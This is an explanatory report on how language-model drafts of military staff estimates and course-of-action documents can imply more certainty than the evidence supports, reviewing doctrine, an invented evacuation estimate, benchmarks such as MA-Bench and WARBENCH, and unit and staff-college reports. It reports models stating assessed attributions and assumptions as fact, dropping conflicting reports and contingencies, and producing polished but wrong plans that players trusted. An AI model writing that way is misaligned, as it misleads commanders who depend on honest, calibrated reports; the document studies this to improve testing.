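# Implicit overconfidence in military plans and staff estimates written by language models

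## Planning documents and how they convey certainty

A planning document is implicitly overconfident when it gives no probability but its text leads readers to be more certain than the evidence supports. Before an operation, military staffs write documents that set out the commander's options, the state of their own and enemy forces, the risks, and a recommendation. The commander relies largely on these documents to make a decision, and language models now draft some of them. Anyone judging such a draft needs to know what the document is for, because an unqualified sentence can do more damage in a recommendation than in a status report.

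### From mission to decision

A commander makes the decisions, and a staff divided into sections such as intelligence, operations and logistics does the analysis and most of the writing. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) divides the work into seven steps: initiation, mission analysis, development of courses of action, their analysis, their validation and comparison, the commander's decision, and writing the plan. The US Army's equivalent, the military decision-making process, also has seven steps, in much the same order. This work produces five kinds of document.

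| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course of action (COA) | The planning group | The commander, then subordinate headquarters | COA development, with refinement during analysis |
| COA comparison | The planning group | The commander, at the decision briefing | After analysis and wargaming |
| Risk assessment | The staff, under the commander's guidance on acceptable risk | The commander | From mission analysis onward, with ratings once COAs exist |
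| Running estimate | Each staff section | The commander and the other sections | Continuously, in planning and in execution |
| Commander's estimate | The commander, usually from a staff draft | The next higher authority | Once the staff has compared the COAs |

A course of action (COA) is one possible way to accomplish the mission. Under NATO doctrine, before the commander sees a COA, planners must test whether it is possible with the time, space and resources likely to be available, whether the gain justifies the losses and resources involved, whether it is complete, whether it differs enough from the other options, and whether it accomplishes the mission. They must adjust or drop any COA that fails a test. A COA that reaches the commander therefore implies that somebody judged it feasible, even if nobody recorded how sure they were.

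In a course of action (COA) comparison, planners rate the surviving options against criteria the commander chose. The commander also picks the rating method, which may be free text, words such as "good" and "bad", numerical scores, rank orders, or plus and minus signs. The planners then recommend the option with the "highest probability for mission success" that stays within acceptable costs and the commander's attitude to risk, but none of the methods on NATO's list yields a probability. A staff can follow the procedure exactly and rank COA 1 above COA 2 without telling the commander whether COA 1 would succeed nine times in ten or four times in ten. Wargaming, in which the staff plays each COA through against the adversary's likely responses, doesn't establish these odds either. NATO treats the results as indications of risk and opportunity that neither validate nor invalidate a COA.

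During mission analysis, the staff lists the source, cause and consequences of each risk. Under NATO doctrine, it cannot yet judge likelihood or impact, because both depend on courses of action (COAs) that have not been developed. The staff adds those two judgements later for each COA that passes the viability tests, and revises them after comparing the COAs. When a commander reads that risk is "low", that word may summarise several ratings of likelihood and impact across several phases.

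A running estimate is one staff section's standing assessment of its own field. Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, in *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a 2024 paper from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned ("LSCO" is large-scale combat operations), quote the definition in the Army's 2019 doctrine: a continuous assessment of whether the current operation is going as the commander intends and whether planned future operations are supportable. They also list the contents that the Army's planning manual, FM 5-0, prescribed in its 2022 edition:

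- facts
- assumptions
- the status of friendly forces, including the location, activity and combat power of subordinate units two echelons down
- enemy activities and capabilities
- civil considerations
- conclusions and recommendations, with the associated risk

The list has entries for assumptions and risk, but none for how confident the section is in what it writes. The manual's full template is longer and includes a line on how weather affects the section's capabilities, which matters for the example below.

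The commander's estimate sets out the options considered and the one recommended. In US joint planning, a combatant commander sends it up the chain of command towards the Secretary of Defense, so its readers are far removed from the evidence. The nearest equivalent in NATO's sequence is the decision step, where the commander bases the choice on the staff's recommendation and a personal estimate, and should explain the reasons for it, including why the risks are accepted.

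### A sample estimate

The following commander's estimate is invented. It concerns the evacuation of civilians, and later examples return to it.

> COA 1 moves 1,200 evacuees by road to the port within 36 hours. The river bridge carries the convoy. Host-nation police keep the route open. If the port closes, evacuees move to the airfield. Risk is low. COA 1 is recommended.

The estimate contains no probability and doesn't mention weather. An officer could read it in fifteen seconds and come away fairly sure that the evacuation will work. Whether that impression is justified depends on the packet, which is the set of source documents the staff or the model used to write the estimate. The packet might include an engineer's report on the bridge or a liaison officer's notes on the police.

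### Facts, assumptions, branches and sequels

Doctrine is the authority for definitions. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026) offers planners further ideas, but its editors present it as a complement to joint and service doctrine.

NATO planners base their analysis on what NATO calls a factor, which is a significant factual statement, known to be true, that has an implication for the operation. They draw a deduction from the factor, then use the deduction to reach a conclusion that requires action. In NATO's example, the existing seaports have limited throughput (the factor), so they cannot take large heavy forces quickly (the deduction). Planners should therefore send enabling forces ahead to expand capacity, arrange use of the ports with the host nation, and have alternatives ready (the conclusions).

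Planners use assumptions where they lack facts. US joint doctrine has long defined an assumption as a supposition that planners take to be true without positive proof because planning cannot continue without it. NATO similarly requires an assumption to be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. Planners may not use assumptions to avoid a critical problem, for instance by assuming away an adversary's capability or crediting their own side with unrealistic successes. They must also check each assumption against the list of risks, and they need a branch plan if an assumption proves false.

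By these definitions, "Host-nation police keep the route open" is an assumption worded as a fact, because it concerns what other people will do over the next 36 hours. The bridge sentence is harder to classify because the estimate alone doesn't show whether anyone has inspected the bridge. If an engineer has inspected it and rated it for the convoy's heaviest vehicle, the rating is a fact and the sentence is a fair deduction from it. If nobody has inspected it, the sentence is an assumption.

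A branch is an option within a phase of an operation that planners prepare in case of an anticipated opportunity or reversal. A sequel is an option for the next operation or phase, based on the likely outcome of the current one. NATO associates branches with the question "what if?" and sequels with "what's next?" In the sample, the move to the airfield is a branch, while a plan to ship the evacuees onward once they reach the port would be a sequel.

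The sample's branch also lacks detail by NATO's standard. In the doctrine's worked example, a commander must decide when to move to an alternative logistics base. The planners record the trigger, which is a threat of ground attack that degrades the main base for over two weeks. They also record the decision that follows and the conditions that must already hold: the other base can receive the force, host-nation security is ready to protect it, and the commander has the authority to move. The sample has a trigger and a destination, but nothing about whether the airfield is open, whether aircraft are available, or how 1,200 people already on the port road would get there.

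### Implied confidence and calibration

Implied confidence is the probability that a reader would give a claim after reading a text that states no number for it. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches frequency, so that claims held at 90% come true about 90% of the time. Suppose that officers read 100 estimates, each stating flatly that a different bridge will carry a convoy, and that they put the chance at 90% every time. If only 70 of the bridges hold, the officers are overconfident by 20 percentage points, partly because of the estimates' wording.

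A particular evacuation happens once or never, so with no frequency to count, the probability readers infer has to be compared with the supported probability, which is the one that the packet, a simulation or an expert panel justifies for the same claim. If the engineer's report supports a 70% chance that this bridge will hold and readers infer 90%, the gap is again 20 points, even if the bridge holds. A draft full of "may" and "possibly" can also leave readers at 50% when the evidence supports 70%, which is no better for a commander who has to choose.

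Prose can overstate certainty through its wording, through its assumptions, or through the branches it lacks.

The wording problem is the easiest to see. "The river bridge carries the convoy" is a bare assertion, a claim with no word to mark how sure the writer is. A hedge, such as "may" or "probably", lowers the certainty of a claim. If the engineer wrote that the bridge would probably take the load and the drafter changed this to "carries", the drafter has hardened the report by restating an uncertain assessment as established fact. Each such change is small, and a reader without the packet cannot notice it.

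Assumptions do damage when a plan presents them as fact, as the police sentence does, and when it leaves them out. The plan also depends on enough vehicles, ships at the port, and evacuees who assemble on time, but these assumptions are missing from it. The omissions are arguably worse, because a sceptical commander can at least challenge a written assumption by asking who said the police will stay.

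The sample plan has a branch for the closure of the port but none for the loss of the bridge or the departure of the police, although it depends on both. A reader who sees one contingency covered may assume that the planners considered the others and judged them unlikely. Weather makes the omission more serious, because heavy rain could flood the approach to the bridge, slow traffic on the road and close the airfield, causing COA 1 and its only branch to fail at the same time.

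These faults need separate repairs, so a reviewer who checks only the hedging will miss a good part of the problem. The sample estimate would still omit the weather even if every sentence contained "probably". Adding a complete list of assumptions would not correct "carries" where the engineer had written "should carry".

### Why staff prose is flat

Military writers learn to be direct because commanders have little time and subordinates who misread an order can get people killed. Army Regulation 25-50, which governs the US Army's correspondence, requires writers to put the main point first and use the active voice. NATO wants the chosen course of action described in language simple enough that "the meaning is unmistakable", with only the information planners need to develop the plan.

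Villanueva and colleagues make the same point about running estimates. They complain that staffs bring commanders raw data, such as vehicle counts and supply quantities, when commanders need conclusions. They propose a format that puts conclusions and recommendations first, whereas the usual templates put them last. In their example, if 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, the staff should give the commander the 9 and keep the 2, 4 and 3 ready in case someone asks.

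This is sensible advice for a busy headquarters, but the sum works only if the inputs are certain. If the four is an assumption and might turn out to be a one, the staff should brief "nine, or six if the police leave". Briefing only "nine" leaves out what the commander most needed to know. The paper's format keeps risk next to the conclusion, and staff officers are expected to show their working on request, but a commander has to suspect a weak input before asking about it.

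These rules allow writers to express uncertainty. "The bridge will probably carry the convoy" is short, active and clear. NATO also expects the decision briefing to cover the assumptions behind the COAs. But editing for brevity creates pressure to leave uncertainty out, because qualifiers can look like padding and caveats can look like material for an annex. A language model that imitates finished staff products, or is told to write in correct military style, could pick up the habit of leaving both out of the main text. Tests are needed to show whether current models do this more than human staff officers.

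### Where language models draft these documents now

The most direct case is COA-GPT, an experimental platform from the US Army's research laboratory that helps planners generate and compare options. The Army announced on DVIDS, the US military's media service, that the platform was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. COA-GPT's designers aim to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, and planners can direct it by drawing on a shared map. The announcement gives no figures on how accurate the platform's output is or how certain readers take that output to be. The laboratory plans to study how such tools shift the responsibilities of planning staffs.

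In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, announced Thunderforge, an AI planning system that would go first to Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a general-purpose AI service for its whole workforce. Users can get a plausible running estimate from a general-purpose assistant just by asking, even if it has no special planning function.

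The fullest account of ordinary staff use comes from three captains of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point about a brigade's training rotation in Louisiana. AI tools extracted tasks and deadlines from the division's order, drafted the mission analysis, and wrote up orders. In one case the lead planner talked through a defensive operation for about twenty minutes, and thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft of the brigade order in the correct format. The brigade produced three complete orders, each in roughly 23 hours. Its officers did not use AI for COA development, the step COA-GPT is designed to speed up, and instead built the concepts by hand at the map.

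The captains also describe a danger they call "hidden confidence", meaning output that is polished and correct in style but wrong. Section chiefs caught incorrect unit names, inverted phase lines, control measures that were not in the original order, and time-distance calculations that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The account includes no error rate and no comparison with orders that people drafted unaided, so it shows that such mistakes occur but gives little indication of how often.

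Hidden confidence in this sense is also narrower than implied overconfidence. A checker can find a wrong unit name by looking at the source packet, but a sentence like "Host-nation police keep the route open" may contradict nothing in the packet, and may even come true, while still leaving the commander surer than the evidence allows. Turning speech into orders is an obvious way to introduce this kind of error, because a planner at a map says "I think the bridge will take it" and the doctrinal format has no natural place for "I think". The captains report that the tool preserved the tactical concept, but they do not say whether it preserved the planners' doubts.

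## What tests of current models have found

Several groups have tested how well language models plan military operations, grading what the models include in a planning document, how good their decisions are, and how many of their COAs could work. None of the tests and field reports described below measured implied confidence in the text of a COA, because none included readers' estimates of how likely the plan was to work. Some of the results are still relevant because they concern faults that make a plan sound more certain than it should, such as stating an unconfirmed report as fact.

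### How MA-Bench grades a mission analysis

The most relevant test is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which asked twenty models to write a mission analysis brief, the document in which a staff sets out its tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a course of action. Each of the ten invented crises has a packet of ten to twelve documents, including intelligence summaries, orders of battle, legal annexes and the commander's guidance. The packets are deliberately incomplete. Some reports are labelled unconfirmed, and some figures from different originators disagree.

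A model receives the whole packet in one prompt and may write up to 3,000 words. The prompt lists twelve parts to cover and includes instructions to keep assumptions "sharply distinguished from facts" and to state any gap in the sources. A model used for drafting in ordinary work may not get such instructions, so it could do worse on these points than it did in the test.

Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements for the ten scenarios. Of these, 1,100 are points that a sound brief should contain. The other 157 describe specific mistakes, and a brief loses marks for each one it contains.

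| Importance | Requirements | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | 484 | +9 |
| Important | 536 | +5 |
| Slightly important | 80 | +2 |
| Detrimental | 82 | −5 |
| Critically detrimental | 75 | −9 |

The score for a brief is

$$S = \frac{A - B}{T}$$

where A is the total weight of the required points that the brief includes, B is the total weight of the wrong moves that it makes (with the minus signs dropped), and T is the total weight of all the required points. A perfect brief scores 1. Take a scenario with three required points weighted 9, 5 and 2 and one wrong move weighted −9. A brief that includes the first two points and avoids the wrong move scores 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that includes all three points but makes the wrong move scores 7/16, or about 0.44.

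Real scenarios have far more requirements, so a single wrong move counts for much less. The required points in an average scenario carry a total weight of about 720, so one critically detrimental move lowers the score by little more than 0.01, and making every listed wrong move would lower it by about 0.15. A tool can therefore score well even if it presents as fact an uncertain report that the whole operation depends on. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues publish the count of wrong moves for this reason, and anyone choosing a tool should look at it separately.

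The judge is a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It receives the brief and the requirements, with the correct answer attached to each, but not the packet. To check the judge, four planners with joint military education credentials independently graded 190 verdicts drawn from ten briefs. The planners had a majority view on 164 of them, and the judge agreed with that view 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54. Pairs of planners averaged 0.43, so overall the judge grades much like another planner.

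Three of the four authors work at Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Its sponsored page *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promotes AI planning agents to military commands. No current model does well on the benchmark, but a finding that models fall short when given one prompt could help a company that offers multi-step agents. The team has released the packets, requirements, briefs and verdicts, so outsiders can regrade the work.

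### What the models missed and got wrong

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements, which covered both points to include and wrong moves to avoid. Its weighted score was 0.574, ahead of xAI's Grok 4.6 at 0.540 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 0.514. The lowest score was 0.302. The margin of error is about ±0.08, so the order of models with similar scores is unreliable.

The benchmark has no human baseline, so it is hard to know whether 62% is bad. The planners graded briefs but wrote none, because writing one takes a planning team a week or more. A staff working to the same word limit might also miss many of the experts' points.

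The models included 58% of required points that appear in a single document in the packet, 49% of those that combine several facts, and 33% of those that a planner must infer. In one scenario, US forces protect Cuban civilians while planners prepare for regime change in case the President orders it. A planner must infer that these two tasks conflict and that the force must keep them apart. A brief that lists both tasks without mentioning the conflict makes the operation look simpler than it is.

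Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the missed points by searching for keywords in the judge's explanations. About 60% were omitted entirely, 8% were incomplete, and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported. The keyword rules could not classify another 28%, so these shares are approximate.

Results varied considerably between parts of the brief. The last column below is the number of graded verdicts divided by 54, the number of briefs the sixteen main models together produced for each scenario.

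| Part of the brief | Required points included | Wrong moves made | Different wrong moves tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 72% | 21% | 31 |
| Known facts | 49% | 44% | 13 |
| Risk | 46% | 24% | 11 |
| Assumptions | 42% | 29% | 15 |
| Decision points and areas to watch | 38% | 59% | 1 |
| Commander's information requirements | 31% | 15% | 2 |

One would expect hardening in the parts on known facts and assumptions. Models made the flagged mistake on 44% of opportunities in the known-facts part and 29% in the assumptions part, even though the prompt had told them to separate facts from assumptions. The 38% rate for decision points also matters, because commanders often choose a branch at a decision point, and later planners have less reason to prepare for a choice that the brief doesn't identify.

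The wrong-move rates are less reliable than the rest of the results. The 44% rests on only thirteen different mistakes, which the judge looked for in many briefs. More seriously, the judge and the planners often disagreed about whether a wrong move was present. A majority of the planners found a critically detrimental move in 2 of 22 sampled verdicts, while the judge found one in 10 of the 22. They agreed on 14 verdicts, or 63.6%. Given how often each side found a mistake, chance alone would produce 53.7% agreement, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.21. For less serious wrong moves, the planners found one in 5 of 20 verdicts and the judge in 9 of the 20, and kappa was 0.37.

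Part of the disagreement may come from the format, because a "pass" on these requirements means that the brief made the mistake, and the planners' notes suggest that this confused them. Before the main grading, the team corrected thirteen requirements that were worded the other way round. If the planners were mostly right, the judge overcounts wrong moves, and the true rates could be well below 44% and 29%. A sample of 42 verdicts is too small to estimate how far below.

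### An attribution hardened into fact

One of the 157 wrong moves is a clear case of hardening. In a scenario called Jagged Anvil, the intelligence summary attributes hostile activity to an Iranian proxy with moderate confidence, based on several sources, and labels the attribution an assessment, not a finding. The requirement is used to check whether the brief treats the attribution as confirmed fact.

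Suppose a brief contains the sentence "An Iranian proxy was responsible." The judge should identify the error and deduct 9 points, the maximum penalty. If the brief instead contains "Analysts assess with moderate confidence that an Iranian proxy was responsible", it loses no points. (Both sentences are invented.) A checker who only compared names and dates with the packet could pass either version. But planners working from the first version would see no need for a course of action that still makes sense if someone else was responsible.

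Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use this requirement to illustrate their method and do not report the share of models that failed it, but anyone could calculate that share from the verdicts they released.

The same test would work on the evacuation estimate. If the engineer wrote that the bridge "should carry" the convoy, an expert could list treating this as confirmed as a wrong move, and a draft that said "The river bridge carries the convoy" would trigger it. But the expert has to think of each mistake in advance, and the verdict is all or nothing. A draft that changed "possibly" to "probably" in a sentence about the police would lose no marks unless a requirement covered that sentence. The benchmark's designers say it "grades the determinations, not the prose", and it doesn't measure how sure a reader is after reading a brief.

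### Omissions and the word limit

An omission raises implied confidence when the missing point would have made the reader less sure. In the evacuation estimate, leaving out the weather does this, but leaving out the police commander's name does not. Many omissions have nothing to do with overconfidence. In the Cuban scenario, one brief from Claude Opus 5 mentioned "willing regional partners" where the packet names seven partner governments. A staff would need those names to call the embassies, but the vaguer phrase gives a reader little reason to think the operation is more likely to succeed.

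The 3,000-word limit makes omissions even harder to interpret. The researchers cut everything past the limit before grading, and Claude Opus 5 exceeded it in 27 of its 30 briefs, so the judge may have marked points as missing that the model had written. Other models stayed within the limit by leaving out material. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded it, but when the researchers removed the limit, the model wrote three times as much and its score rose from 0.485 to 0.562.

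All twenty models also wrote briefs without the length limit. Eighteen scored higher, the average gain was about 0.10, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with a score of 0.699. Many apparent oversights in the shorter briefs were therefore choices about what to include. Staff officers also make these choices when they shorten a document, and leaving out a minor point to save space does not imply certainty.

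The length limit doesn't explain all the omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B wrote fewer than 1,800 words even when free to write more, and their scores fell slightly. The 285 briefs that never reached the limit included only 36% of the required decision points and 28% of the commander's information requirements.

Someone choosing a drafting tool needs to know why the weather paragraph is missing, even though the plan looks equally safe to the commander whatever the reason. A tester can run the same packet with and without a word limit and see which caveats return. If the weather reappears in the longer version, a better instruction about what to keep may be enough. If it doesn't, the model has probably not connected the weather to the plan, and a person or another tool will have to look for that connection.

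### Missing and contradictory information

A good draft should become more tentative as the evidence gets worse. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Each model had to recommend what a commander should do. The researchers then repeated the scenarios after deleting some sentences or replacing some information with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible.

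Removing a small share of the information lowered decision quality only slightly. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the test, scored 0.84 for decision quality with full information, 0.82 with 20% missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. Contradictory information did more damage, and the model's score fell to 0.48 when 40% of the information was in conflict.

These falls are not evidence of overconfidence, since anyone who loses half the relevant facts will make worse decisions. The decision quality score covers choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting one's own side, but not admitting doubt. A course of action that included the warning "two reports disagree about the northern road, and this plan relies on one of them" could get the same score as one that left out the disagreement.

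More relevant here, the researchers read the outputs and found that when information about terrain and civilians was missing but troop numbers remained, models often just compared those numbers. They did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. When reports contradicted each other, models tended to pick one and ignore the other. In the evacuation case, a model given one report that the police will stay and another that they are leaving would write only "Host-nation police keep the route open."

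Li and colleagues describe the risk as "confidently flawed recommendations", but "confidently" is their impression, because they did not count how often the models hedged, mentioned the conflict or stated an assumption. The prompts also asked for a detailed, specific course of action, which encourages firm answers. Three of the tested models did the scoring, and the comparison with human experts covered only legal judgements in 27 scenarios. The researchers ran the tests in January and February 2026, and successors to the leading models have since come out, so the pattern is worth testing for in a current tool but may no longer hold.

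In one published COA, DeepSeek-V3.2 was given a scenario in which rebels hold a building that overlooks the government side's supply route. It proposed broadcasting a fake order on the rebels' radio frequency so that they would leave the roof and start fighting one another. It predicted "one of two outcomes, both favorable", and the plan includes no outcome in which the rebels recognise the trick and stay where they are. Near the end, there is a caveat that the plan is risky because it depends on irrational behaviour, but the next sentence mostly withdraws it by calling this "a sound bet". A method that only counted hedging words would still give the plan some credit for the caveat. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate failure, so it doesn't show how common such passages are.

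### What the Air Force counted as viable

The best-known favourable result comes from the US Air Force's DASH trials, in which companies' AI tools and human operators worked on the same battle management problems. In the third trial, in autumn 2025, 97% of the best tool's options were judged viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those people produced. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, reports these figures but does not define "viable" or identify who judged the options. People typically took around 19 minutes to produce their options, while the tools could finish in under a minute.

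Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the trials, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which some forgot under pressure. The company with the 97% tool had also cleaned the spreadsheets and converted the text into a form its software could use. Ohlund judged none of the industry tools ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in his team's process for producing an executable plan.

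The second trial, earlier in 2025, had gone less well. AI tools produced ten courses of action (COAs) in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, but some of the AI's COAs would not have worked. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude described the errors as subtle, such as not accounting for which kind of sensor suited the weather. The Department of War nevertheless said the tools were as accurate as people. It cited one case in which 70% of recommendations were valid and one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

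A tester can't judge whether the wording of COAs is overconfident without knowing how often the COAs are workable. If officers read flatly worded COAs and were 95% sure that each one was workable, they would be about right with the best tool from the third trial. They would be 25 points too confident with the tool from the second trial that was valid 70% of the time, and 47 points too confident with the human COAs from the third trial, even if the wording were identical in all three cases.

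A viable plan can still be unlikely to succeed. COA 1 in the evacuation estimate might pass a viability check because the road is long enough for the convoy, the bridge rating is adequate and the timetable adds up. But its chance of success could be 40% if the police are likely to leave. The 97% figure does not measure that chance or whether the text makes it clear.

The trials also give little information about missing contingencies. The simulation did not fully include weather, and human controllers added events such as airfield closures by hand. Neither published account specifies how many of the tools in the third trial were language models. The Air Force held a follow-up called MASH in May 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reported that early results again showed faster decisions, though the data were still being analyzed.

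### Reports from units and staff colleges

Colonel Ryan Bell, a brigade commander in the 101st Airborne Division, was positive about AI tools for most staff work, including mission analysis and orders, but not for developing courses of action. This fits the account of three of the division's captains. "Large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space," Bell said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*. The tools helped the brigade send out a warning order in under half an hour, and subordinate battalions finished their defensive preparations 72 hours early. Bell gave no error rates, and the speed of the work doesn't show whether the orders were overconfident.

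In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) tried to automate course of action development using a commercial platform from Palantir. The platform produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it also misinterpreted data and gave inconsistent outputs. Inconsistency matters for implied confidence because a commander normally sees one draft, which doesn't show whether a second run would have recommended a different course of action.

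The best evidence of an effect on readers comes from a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team that asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan early in the game. The plan looked reasonable but did not account for limits on resources. The players took thirty minutes to notice, and even then one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is far behind current models. The episode also cannot separate the effect of the wording from a general tendency to trust machines, since nobody gave a second team the same plan with its assumptions written out.

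In their other example, students were preparing a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack, and neither they nor the model brought up Taiwan. The facilitator noticed the omission only at the end. A reviewer who checked a draft against the scenario documents would also have missed it, because the documents did not mention Taiwan.

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) found that students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model mainly during mission analysis and were keener on it outside their own specialities, where they were often less able to check its output. An artillery officer assigned to plan logistics, for example, was much more eager to use it than he was in his own field. Such an officer would probably struggle to notice when a draft presents an assumption about fuel or transport as fact. The study relied on surveys and usage rates and did not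 grade the plans.

*AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which a model played a corps headquarters for 61 students. Intelligence and executive summaries, which had rarely exceeded three pages, grew to an average of 20. The article is mostly favourable, but it warns of "voluminous but shallow products". Length alone can suggest that somebody has considered everything. The instructors also fed the model's summaries back into it as reference material, and by the third day it was projecting enemy movements five days ahead. In a real headquarters, a guess in Monday's summary could become a source for Wednesday's estimate this way, without anyone having confirmed it.

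Another group at the same college got a model to state its uncertainty in numbers. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes students who used Claude to work out which of five courses of action the enemy was following. They told it to cite its sources and to stop and ask if information was missing or contradictory. After 40 updates, Claude put the most likely course at 60–65% and the next at 30–35%, listed the evidence for each, and explained why the evidence conflicted. Students who thought the enemy's bridging equipment deserved more weight could see where they disagreed with Claude's assessment and argue the point.

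Even this report is inconsistent about certainty. It gives some of the remaining courses of action a probability below 5% but labels them "DENIED", which many readers would take to mean zero. An estimate of 60–65% is much easier to test than "Risk is low", but Noll and McConnell don't say which course the enemy was actually following.

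## Deciding what each claim should be measured against

A tester can compare an estimate of "60–65%" with what happens. But most sentences in a planning document contain no number, and some, such as orders, cannot be right or wrong. The tester therefore has to split the document into individual claims, decide which can be overconfident, and choose something to compare each one with.

### Six kinds of claim

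| Kind | Invented example | What would make it overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Reported fact | The engineer rated the bridge at 40 tonnes. | The packet has no such report, or a more doubtful one |
| Assumption | We assume that the port stays open. | Closure is more likely than readers think |
| Forecast | The convoy will reach the port by dusk. | Such convoys arrive late more often than readers expect |
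| Causal claim | Moving at night will reduce attacks. | The evidence for this effect is weaker than readers think |
| Recommendation | The staff recommends COA 1. | Only the claims that support it can be overconfident |
| Order | B Company will guard the bridge. | Nothing |

"Police will hold the route" could be a forecast or an order, because military writers use "will" for both. If the commander has authority over the police, it is an order. If the police then leave, they have failed to carry it out, but an order can't be false, so it can't be overconfident either. A foreign commander running an evacuation has no authority over the host nation's police, so in that commander's plan the sentence is a forecast. A reader who was 90% sure of it was too sure if the evidence supported only 60%.

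Orders often depend on forecasts. "B Company will guard the bridge for 36 hours" makes sense only if B Company has enough soldiers to do it. A tester should record that assumption as a separate claim and leave the order itself unscored.

Similarly, "COA 1 is recommended" is true as soon as the staff recommends it, but a reader will also infer that COA 1 is likely to work and that it is better than the alternatives. The tester can measure both inferences. Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe an officer who worried about recommending an AI-generated COA to his commander without being able to say why. A model will give reasons if asked, but the three writers warn that it may invent these too. So the tester should score the reasons in the document, which are the ones the commander reads.

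A tester can measure an assumption about the future, such as "Host-nation police keep the route open", in the same way as a forecast.

### The sample estimate, line by line

The six sentences of the evacuation estimate contain more than six claims.

| Sentence | Claim to measure | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| COA 1 moves 1,200 evacuees by road to the port within 36 hours. | There are 1,200 evacuees. | Reported fact, if the packet contains a count |
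| | All of them reach the port within 36 hours. | Forecast |
| The river bridge carries the convoy. | The bridge bears every vehicle that has to cross. | Forecast if it rests on an engineer's rating, otherwise an assumption |
| Host-nation police keep the route open. | The police stay until the last vehicle has passed. | Assumption about the future |
| If the port closes, evacuees move to the airfield. | After a closure, the evacuees can reach the airfield and leave from it. | Order, with a conditional forecast behind it |
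| Risk is low. | None until someone defines the harm and the period | Forecast |
| COA 1 is recommended. | COA 1 is likelier to succeed than the other COAs, at an acceptable cost. | Recommendation, with a comparison behind it |

The estimate contains no causal claim. "Risk is low because the police keep the route open" would be one, and to check it, a tester would have to compare the risk with and without the police.

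The airfield sentence doesn't predict that the port will close, so only the cases in which it does close should count. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating every claim as verifiable can include hypotheticals and penalise a text unfairly. If the port closes in 10 of 100 simulated runs and the evacuees get out through the airfield in 4 of those 10, the figure to use is 40%.

### Extracting claims automatically

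A person can split a one-page estimate in a few minutes, but a test with thousands of drafts needs a language model to do it, and the model will make some mistakes.

The claims that models extract from a text are mostly faithful to it. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from encyclopedic answers. One claim misstated the original, 13 made no sense on their own, and the model left out 3 claims. *VetScore* (2026) reports problems in 11 of 120 passages about veterinary medicine, most of them minor, and no omissions.

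Other tests found many more omissions. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compared four methods of extracting claims from Microsoft Copilot's answers. Depending on the method, 89% to 99% of the extracted claims followed from the source, but the methods missed 8% to 44% of the checkable details. VeriScore's claims followed from the source most often, but it also missed the most details. In *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026), a model fully or partly matched only 190 of the 338 claims (56%) that a researcher had found in tweets about a US election.

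None of these studies used military plans, so these rates may not carry over to them. VeriScore's good record on faithfulness may not hold either, since *TriQua* (2026) reports that VeriScore sometimes added context that was not in the source when it was used on other texts.

In a test of confidence, the most harmful extraction error is a small change of meaning, which accounted for 5 of the 11 problems in *VetScore*. If the extractor turns "the police will probably stay" into "the police will stay", the tester will wrongly blame the draft for the overconfidence. The extraction prompt should therefore tell the model to copy every hedge and every attribution, such as "the liaison officer reports". A word search can then find hedges in the original sentence that are missing from the extracted claim.

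Errors in splitting text into claims also matter. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) describes a manual check of 50 sets of extracted biomedical claims. In 12 sets the model had split one fact into redundant claims, in 8 it had merged several facts into one claim, and in 3 it had invented a claim. Redundant claims do little harm in fact-checking, but they count the same fact more than once in an average of confidence gaps. Merged claims are more dangerous because a checker can accept the whole claim on evidence for only part of it, as *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes. For example, it could accept "The bridge and the road are open" based on a report about the bridge alone.

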